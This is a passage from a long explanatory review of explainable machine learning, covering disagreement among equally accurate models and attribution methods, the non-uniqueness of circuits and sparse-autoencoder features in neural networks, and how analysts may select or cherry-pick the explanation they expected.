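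Thackshanaramana argues that the disagreement comes from the type of model, and that more data would not remove it when features interact. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, trees can learn the product, but a linear model has to approximate it with separate weights. Model type can't be the only cause, though, because Brunet and colleagues found large disagreements after changing only the random seed. Thackshanaramana also counts two models as agreeing if they give the same yes-or-no answer, even if one predicts a risk of 51 percent and the other 95.

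Only some datasets have this problem. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) trained a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets, then ran software that spent an hour searching for more accurate models. For about a third of the datasets, the forest's most important feature stayed in the top three in every more accurate model. For roughly another third, it fell out of the top three in almost all of them. On heart disease data, height looked harmful in some models and protective in others, so an analyst could search for a model that gives the answer they want.

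### Two true explanations

Two equally accurate models can have different explanations that are both correct. One of the lender's rules depends only on missed payments and another depends only on calls, so their explanations differ. Anyone can confirm both explanations by changing one feature at a time and running the rules again. Brunet and colleagues note that a faithful explanation *should* change when the model's computation changes.

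Analysts need to rule out noise from the explanation method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that rerunning SHAP on the same model and case can give substantially different results, because SHAP usually estimates its scores from random samples. Brunet and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same samples for every model, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would have received identical explanations. The differences they measured therefore came from the models.

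The explanation that matters to Dana is the one for the model that rejected her. Other models don't make it false, but they affect how long she can rely on it. If the bank retrains its model next month, a change that would have won approval today may no longer be enough. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that averaging several models makes explanations more consistent, though it treats the problem as unsolved. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, suggest that a bank look within the Rashomon set for a model that is slightly less accurate but doesn't rely on race or gender. If the set contains no such model, the bank at least learns that, with its data, it can't avoid relying on race or gender without losing more accuracy.

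Rival models are a much bigger problem for claims about the world. Suppose an economist explains the missed-payment rule correctly and concludes that collection calls carry no information about default. That conclusion is wrong, because the call rule predicts default almost as well from calls alone. *But Are You Sure?* warns that explaining one of several near-best models may reveal little about the process that produced the data, and notes that scientists already use such explanations in fields including genomics and materials discovery.

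D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the danger with an epidemic model. Suppose cases are growing by about 10 percent a day. People might stay infectious for ten days and infect two others each, or stay infectious for two and a half days and infect 1.25 others each. Both versions fit the early case counts. But if nothing else changes, a standard epidemic model predicts that about 80 percent of people will eventually catch the disease in the first version and about 37 percent in the second. More early case counts would not show which version is right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that when incompatible explanations imply the same observations, accuracy can't show that either is true. Penalizing complexity may select one, but doesn't make it true. To distinguish the two versions of the epidemic, researchers could follow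 some patients and measure how long they stay infectious.

When no such measurement is available, researchers can at least report how much their conclusion depends on the model they chose. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) introduces the *hacking interval*, which gives the smallest and largest values a result could take if another honest researcher made different but reasonable choices. Like model class reliance, one version covers every model that fits the data well enough, but it applies to any quantity of interest. If an estimated effect is positive across that whole interval, its sign doesn't depend on which of those models the researcher chose.

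Even then, the effect may not be causal. Fisher and colleagues show that reliance reflects the size of a treatment's effect only under strong conditions. One is that treated and untreated people are comparable once the analyst accounts for the other recorded variables. Reliance also depends on how many people got the treatment. If almost every patient in the data took a drug, scrambling the record of who took it would barely change any model's predictions, so every good model would have a reliance close to 1 even if the drug saved lives.

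## Does looking inside a neural network single out one explanation?

The lender's missed-payment model and its collection-call model can agree about every real applicant, but anyone who reads the two formulas will see that they differ. Mechanistic interpretability tries to make neural networks readable in the same way, by translating their inner computations into algorithms that people can understand (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

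A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, using weights set in training, and passes on a result called its *activation*. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, and can overwrite any activation and rerun the network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal steps are already an explanation of its outputs, so researchers have a definite explanation to extract. In their view, an explanation has to match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs.

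If they are right, inspecting a network carefully enough should leave only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively, and found that thousands of conflicting explanations passed the field's usual tests.

### Two ways to search a network

One strategy starts with the network's parts. Researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the neurons and connections that carries out the behaviour, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. To score a circuit, they run it without the rest of the network. If X is the set of test inputs, g(x) the full network's output and S(x) the circuit's output, then

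circuit error = 1 − (number of x in X with S(x) = g(x)) / |X|

This is 1 minus the circuit's fidelity. An error of 0 means that the circuit and the network agree on every test input.

The other strategy is to guess the algorithm first, then look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function called XOR. One algorithm for XOR works out "at least one" and "both", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain neuron holds "both". She runs the network on (1,0), where "both" is false, and records the neuron's activation. Then she runs it on (1,1) and replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. In the algorithm, switching "both" to false changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 1. If the network's output also changes to 1, her guess passes this test.

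*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests that the guess passes:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with A(b, s) = N(b, s)) / n²

Here b is the input the researcher runs, s is the input that supplies the transplanted value, and A(b, s) and N(b, s) are the outputs of the algorithm and the network after the transplant. With n possible inputs there are n² pairs, so XOR has 16. An IIA of 1 means the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every transplant. IIA is a harder test than circuit error because it covers situations that never arise when the network runs normally.

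### Thousands of explanations for a four-line table

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits with zero error. For each circuit, they listed the consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average and 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect IIA, including several for each algorithm.

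In a second XOR network from the same work, one neuron has two possible readings. Its activation is high when neither input is 1, medium when one is, and low when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the analyst puts the cut-off between low and medium, and "neither" if the cut-off is between medium and high. A neighbouring neuron has the same pattern. The circuit that contains them has 24 consistent readings. Half assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to its neighbour, and the other half do the reverse. Four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues considered for this network fitted it perfectly.

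They then trained many networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of networks had exactly one algorithm placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

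Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on up to six logic gates at once, expecting that networks with more tasks would have less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and did not change significantly after that. Adding noise to the training inputs left fewer perfect circuits but more interpretations overall, and made no significant difference to the algorithm-first results.

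They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the circuits in its early layers, which have hundreds of units, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each of these can be combined with any valid circuit in the early layers, so if the early layers have at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

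These totals are hard to interpret. The search for circuits allowed superfluous parts, so two circuits that differ by one idle connection count separately. But Méloux and colleagues also missed some explanations, because they skipped the densest circuits in the experiments with many networks and never considered gates spread over several neurons. The tasks matter too, since XOR has only four inputs and a wrong explanation therefore has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they want anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would.

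Some of the explanations may also be compatible. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that people describe computations at several levels. For example, the same training program can be correctly described as running stochastic gradient descent, a specific version of it called Adam, or Adam with a certain learning rate. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing the behaviour and the type of explanation in advance. Even so, the neuron with three activation levels arguably carries both "not both" and "neither", so the two readings conflict only about which of these the later neurons use.

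### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, but they can find several and compare them. A common test uses sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit for this task in GPT-2, an early language model, and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 of the network's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, though the average circuit had more than 900.

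Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has many valid circuits for a task and no privileged one, but their tests also suggest that the circuits share a common core. Deleting either of the first two circuits from the network reduced accuracy to about chance, even though more than 90 percent of the other circuit's connections remained. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were enough on their own to produce the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7 percent accuracy.

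Removing any one of those three from the full network lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. When Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three.

How much the circuits differ also depends on how much of the network's behavior they have to reproduce. In these tests, a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this target with a stricter one, which required the circuit to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 percent of their combined connections under the looser target and 34 percent under the stricter one. The stricter target reduced the disagreement but did not single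 out one circuit.

Two circuits with different wiring may also perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should predict D. They used five sets of words, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed. They ran three searches per set in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed by band, but connections found with one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands.

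To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The tests distinguished the two computations. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a search several times and keeping the connections that turn up in most runs.

In other cases the difference between circuits is real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when two tasks were variants of each other, a circuit from one worked faithfully on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. So a researcher who finds two circuits should test each on the other's inputs before deciding whether they are one explanation or two. How circuits vary also depends on the parts they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components change little between examples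 or between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change between examples.

A popular kind of demonstration changes a group of neurons and shows that the model's answer changes too. When researchers at the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons such a demonstration needs. He tested groups of 12 neurons that he chose in three smaller models, rather than Goodfire's 18, and tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. He overwrote the neurons with their activations from a question about only the first step of the riddle, because the answer to that step is Simba.

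Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 such riddles, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Often a few of the 12 were enough, and in 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the preference. Such pairs of subsets were found in 13 of the 15 riddles where the model's confidence in its answer had been lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been higher. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory because he chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results.

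### Features that depend on a random seed

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers then label each feature by the texts that activate it. Some hoped the list would contain the features the network really uses.

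Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, but they started from different random weights. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the network. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other. They counted a pair as shared if the two detecting vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, and the two writing vectors did too. By this measure, 42 percent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35 percent of the features in any one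 of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unmatched features made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. However, features that recurred in more runs had more accurate descriptions on average.

The overlap depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. It rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew, and an older design was more consistent than the newer one. Earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90 percent overlap using the older design and fewer features. Researchers could therefore choose a design for its consistency, but the features it finds could still be an artefact of that design. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a feature list as a "pragmatically useful decomposition"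 of the network's activity.

### When an explanation only appears to work

Researchers use the term *interpretability illusion* for internal evidence that looks convincing but misleads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron could appear to represent one simple concept when they looked at the sentences from one dataset that activated it most, and a different concept when they used another dataset.

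Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined transplants that replace a layer's activity along only one direction. Such a transplant may switch on a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose one neuron in a network is 2 when a name is female and 0 when it is male, but no later part of the network uses it. A second neuron affects the output but is always 0 in normal operation, so neither neuron carries the name's gender to the output. A researcher picks the diagonal direction that weights both neurons equally, and copies the value along it from a female name, (2,0), to a male name, (0,0). The male name's activations become (1,1). The output changes because the copying moved gender information from the unused neuron into the second one, which does not happen in normal operation. The researcher may wrongly conclude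 that the network normally uses this diagonal to carry gender.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations found with their method are still useful because they let people predict and control the network. In the two-neuron example, the researcher can change the output by moving along the diagonal, and she is mistaken only about how the network normally produces that output.

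Yavuz found a related problem with setting neurons to zero, a common way of disabling them. In a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on them for every question. The first test made these neurons seem to hold facts about capitals, but the second gave no sign that they held the answer to any particular question.

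### A flexible enough map fits almost any algorithm

Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so before a transplant researchers apply a *map* that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. Afterwards they convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matching or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. This algorithm did not line up with groups of the network's neurons, but it did fit after a simple rotation of the coordinates.

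In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that one could list all possible inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these conditions, every input produces different activations in each layer, so the map can work like a lookup table. The map can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by identifying the input from its activations, calculating whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and selecting activations that lead to the required output.

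They also trained such maps. On the task with the two names, a complicated map reached an IIA of 100 percent even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But this remedy assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though researchers have found some in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage stronger, and see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

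Another remedy is to test the map on unfamiliar cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated map did badly, as a lookup table would. This seems the more promising check because it doesn't require a prior view about how networks store information. The test cases have to differ enough from the training cases, though, since the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names.

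*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further safeguards, such as forbidding two variables to share the same parts, penalising maps that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once. It concludes that these make contrived maps harder to pass off but don't rule them out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where a variable is in the network, unless the researcher also ties each variable to a specific block of coordinates.

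### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network has one ideal explanation and that researchers should try to approximate it. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is possible. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They also note that people may want a single explanation because several incompatible ones don't feel like understanding.

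Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers who want one explanation can find it by preferring the simplest, since simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for every part it leaves out. They also suggest validating each explanation against several criteria. Nobody has shown that such requirements would leave only one explanation of a large model.

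Alternatively, we can ask only that an explanation be useful for a stated purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model can change the neurons in a circuit and see whether the behaviour changes as intended. If it does, the existence of other circuits may not matter. Other circuits are a greater concern for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because a second set of neurons might still produce it.

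The demands are highest when researchers want to show that a model lacks something. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features might let people verify that a model will never lie. Such a list need not be unique, but it must include every relevant feature. If training with a new random seed produces thousands of features missing from the first list, then the absence of a lying feature from that list is weak evidence that the model has none.

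## How do analysts come to choose the explanation they expected?

Suppose an analyst at Dana's bank has to report, in one sentence, why the forest rejected Dana. The analyst has read hundreds of loan files and expects the main reason to be Dana's short credit history. She runs SHAP, and debt gets the largest score. This surprises her, so she checks her settings. She had used independent replacement even though debt and account age are correlated in the bank's data, so she switches to conditional replacement. Now account age gets the largest score. That fits what she knows about lending, so she reports it and doesn't mention the first run.

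A colleague would find nothing wrong with any single step the analyst took. Two reasonable settings gave different answers, analysts have no agreed rule for choosing between them, and she reported only the one that made sense to her. But she would also have reported account age if it had come first on the first run, because she would have had no reason to check her settings. She would have reported debt only if it had come first under every setting she thought to try. Her report is therefore weak evidence that account age matters most to the forest.

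### Picking a result without fishing for it

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe the same problem in psychology, where researchers look for statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. Write y for the data, φ for the researcher's choices (such as which people to exclude), and T(y; φ) for the test that results. The researcher can then proceed in several ways:

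- She fixes φ before seeing the data and computes T(y; φ).
- She computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have made different choices if the data had looked different.
- She computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. This is "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think researchers mostly run one reasonable analysis that they chose after looking at the data, rather than regularly fishing for results. Choosing an analysis this way is harder to notice than fishing, because a researcher who ran only one test may conclude that she has nothing to worry about.

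One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. The effect was not significant among American students when the researchers used the questionnaire from the Danish part of the study. The researchers then dropped two questions they judged unreliable in the United States, and the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that dropping the questions may have made perfect sense, but they object that the decision depended on the data, so readers can't take the significance at face value.

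Similarly, the bank's analyst examined the surprising answer more closely than she would have the expected one, though she was not searching for a way to blame account age.

Suppose a model has seven features and an analyst can choose among six explanation methods. If each method ranked the features at random, a given feature would have a 14 percent chance of coming first in any one ranking and a 60 percent chance of coming first in at least one of the six. Real methods don't rank at random, so the analyst's room for choice depends on how much the methods disagree.

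### How much the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features matter most, how those features rank, and in which direction each one moves the prediction.

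The researchers turned these expectations into measures. Suppose two methods give these top four features for Dana:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt (against her) | debt (against her) |
| 2 | account age (against her) | account age (for her) |
| 3 | recent inquiries (for her) | late payments (for her) |
| 4 | late payments (for her) | number of accounts (for her) |

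The lists share three of four features, so *feature agreement* is 0.75. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, here debt and account age, so it is 0.5. *Sign agreement* counts shared features with the same direction, here debt and late payments, so it is also 0.5. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same direction, and only debt has both, so it is 0.25. Two other measures compare the order of all the features, or of any group the user cares about. One is the correlation between the rankings, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

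Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient times Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. They applied these methods to models that predict COMPAS risk scores, German credit risk, the topics of news articles, and the objects in photographs.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with Gradient times Input. Methods from different pairs disagreed much more, as expected if they measure different things. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement was higher, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such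 lists must share at least three.

The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest in each article, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This test is strict, since a word that one method ranks third and the other ranks fourth counts as a mismatch. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. A looser test measures the share of top words that two methods have in common, in any order. Plain gradients and Gradient times Input scored 0.61 on this test, where random rankings would score about 0.25.

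When LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of photographs, they agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and there was almost no correlation (0.001) between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. A photograph has far fewer regions than pixels, so fewer scores can differ. An analyst who chooses the size of the units therefore also influences how much the methods seem to conflict.

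*Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that much of the reported disagreement is between methods that compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". On this view, an analyst should check that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before interpreting a conflict between them. This is good advice, but it doesn't help someone reading a report that gives only one method's ranking, because they don't know that the analyst could have reported other rankings, which may also be correct.

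### How 25 people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then studied how people deal with these conflicts. They recruited 13 academic researchers and 12 people from industry, about half of whom had also given interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions, picked from cases where the methods disagreed strongly. In 68 percent of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

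Whenever participants saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38 percent of cases they answered "it depends". Otherwise they had clear favourites: participants chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient times Input in only 7 percent. Their reasons fell mainly into these groups:

| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
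| The method has better theory or is more recent | 33% |
| The explanation matches intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% |

Of the reasons people give for choosing an explanation, only intuition leads them towards the one they expected. One academic who relied on intuition chose SHAP because "it better aligns with my guess, which is not necessary true". Someone who always uses SHAP because she likes its theory may be choosing poorly, but she chooses before seeing the result. Academics cited intuition more often than people from industry did (40 percent against 26 percent).

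Intuition can help an analyst catch mistakes. If an explanation of a credit model gives most of the weight to the applicant's row number in the spreadsheet, she is right to suspect one. But her knowledge of lending is about who repays loans, and the explanation is supposed to describe what the model computes. If the model has learned something foolish, a faithful explanation will look foolish too. An analyst who rejected every strange explanation of the pneumonia model would never have found out that it treated asthma as protective.

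The researchers also asked participants about their own work. Of the 19 who used explanation methods and answered, 14 had seen methods disagree. Half of these 14 resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five described no way of resolving them and were mostly unsure what to do. Only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. Analysts can easily change an unwritten rule when they dislike the result, though these numbers are small and a personal rule is not necessarily biased.

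### Choosing the model for its explanation

An analyst can also keep the explanation method fixed and change the model. Sharma and colleagues use the term *X-hacking* for deliberately searching through accurate models for one with the desired explanation. The name comes from "p-hacking", the practice of running tests until one is significant. Their *confirmatory Rashomon set* contains the models that are at least as accurate as a baseline and support the desired conclusion. An analyst who reports a model from this set can defend its accuracy and state its SHAP values correctly. She misleads readers only by leaving out the other models.

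This set can be empty. In about a third of their 23 datasets, none of the better models moved the baseline's top feature out of the top three, so an analyst who wanted to play down that feature would have had no better model to report. In another third, nearly every better model did so, and an analyst would be more selective in reporting the baseline than in reporting one of them. The remaining datasets are the most worrying, because the better models were divided and the analyst could defend either answer.

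With the heart disease data, for example, an analyst could confidently present a chart in which height protects the heart, and readers would not know that other accurate models showed the opposite.

Sharma and colleagues also searched deliberately for such models. For 14 of the 23 datasets, the search took less than six minutes to find one that was more accurate than the baseline and demoted its top feature. But when they tried to minimise the importance of 92 leading features, they found no suitable model for 20 of them. Their simulations suggest this is because analysts can shift credit away from a feature only when other features carry the same information.

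The baseline for these results was a random forest with default settings, and a model could beat it without being one of the best available. The confirmatory set may therefore include models that a stricter tolerance would exclude.

The choice of model can also affect a fairness audit. Thackshanaramana found that 76.8 percent of pairs of models with the same prediction differed on at least one of the top three features. In census data, sex could appear in the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that made the same prediction about the same person. An auditor who saw only the tree-based model's explanation would have nothing to flag, even if nobody had chosen that model to pass the audit.

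### Showing only one picture

People can also be selective in how they display an explanation. Rudin complains that people who demonstrate saliency maps often show only the map for the correct label. Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph "screwdriver", and the map highlights the metal shaft. That looks like a sensible reason. But the network also scores the label "syringe", and the map for that label may highlight the shaft too. Together, the maps would show that the network attends to the shaft, but not why it scores "screwdriver" higher. A viewer who sees only the first map will probably fill in that reason herself.

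This can happen without anyone rejecting a surprising result. The person giving the demonstration may never have generated the second map, because it seemed natural to explain only the right answer.

### When an explanation makes sense, people stop checking

Psychologists call the general tendency *confirmation bias*. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI, summarises earlier research that describes this bias as largely unintentional. It affects which information people look for, how they read ambiguous evidence, and what they remember. The paper also cites a finding that people became more certain of a judgement when AI advice agreed with it.

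People seem to prefer explanations that fit what they already know or believe. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) favoured such explanations, and for loan decisions, many confidently named income or employment as the critical factor. But they were judging which explanation they liked, not which one described the model correctly.

Data scientists do this too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a dataset about people's incomes that contained planted flaws, a model trained on it, and a tool for explaining the model. For one flaw, the researchers changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants noticed anything suspicious about it. Another wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average,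 participants found 2.5 of the six flaws, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw the real explanations, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed most important. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. One of them used a scrambled chart to explain why an educated, married, full-time worker would have a high income, "which makes actual sense".

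This is good evidence that people can rationalize a wrong explanation. It is weaker evidence that they favor a particular answer, because about half the participants did not understand what the scores in the charts meant. Many may have trusted the charts without reading them closely. Participants with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

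People can see several explanations at once and still not correct a mistake. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes participants who used a dashboard with different kinds of explanation. One looked at a curve of how a prediction changed with the number of loans and concluded that this feature had helped the applicant. A counterfactual explanation on the same dashboard listed the smallest changes that would alter the decision, and the number of loans was not among them. The participant took its absence as confirmation, but a feature can have a large effect without being part of the smallest change. Another participant couldn't make sense of the feature scores, ignored them, and relied on the curve alone. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often extra explanations fail to correct a mistake.

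Greater confidence doesn't show that an explanation has helped, either. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases. The analysts said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions when they had only the model's risk score, and 36 percent when they also had LIME explanations. But none of the explanation methods significantly reduced the money lost through wrong decisions, and random explanations led to similar losses. The analysts did rate the random explanations as less useful, so they could tell nonsense from something reasonable, but this didn't improve their decisions.

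### Does this happen in real reports?

There is much better evidence that analysts can choose the explanation they expected than that they do. Sharma and colleagues state that they present no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild". Krishna and colleagues come closest to observing innocent selection, since some of their participants openly preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. But those participants were choosing between charts in a survey, with no manager waiting for an answer, no report to write and no way to run further tests on the model. Selection might be more common at work because of the pressure, or less common because analysts can investigate further.

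None of these studies followed analysts from their first run to their finished report, so none measured how often analysts leave out an explanation they didn't like. This is also hard to measure from published reports, because a table of SHAP values looks the same whether it came from the first run or the tenth.

Gelman and Loken describe a partly similar response from psychology researchers. When critics raised the problem with some of their studies, the researchers replied that they had done only one analysis of the data they had. They never claimed to have fixed every detail of the analysis in advance. The bank's analyst couldn't say she had done only one analysis, but if asked, she could honestly say that she had corrected a setting.

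## Can a selected explanation be detected or prevented?

An outsider can show that a bank selected its explanation only if they know which explanations the bank could have given and how it was supposed to choose among them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define cherry-picking in these terms in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. An explanation provider's *specification* consists of the models and explanation methods they consider and a rule for ranking the results. The provider cherry-picks if they report anything other than the top-ranked explanation. The definition doesn't require intent, so it also covers an analyst who selects without noticing.

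### One refusal, five counterfactuals

In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Any of five changes would have got her the loan:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| B | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| C | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
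| D | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| E | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it has to report A, which suggests that gender affects its decisions. Reporting C instead would be cherry-picking. But the lender can look at the list first and then announce that its rule was to choose the shortest distance, which ranks C first. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment *omittance*.

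The trick works because distance is a respectable rule. Distance also depends on a less visible choice of how to scale each feature. Hinns and colleagues rescale income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the rows of the example, and count a change of gender or job as 1. If the lender rescaled income over a range of €200,000 and age over 60 years, A would narrowly rank first on distance too.

### What an auditor can find

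Hinns and colleagues then tried this on census data, with a random forest that predicts income. For each person, they ran DiCE with ten random seeds. DiCE is a program that looks for counterfactuals by randomly swapping in values from other people's records. The simulated provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the code, the seeds and the stated ranking rule.

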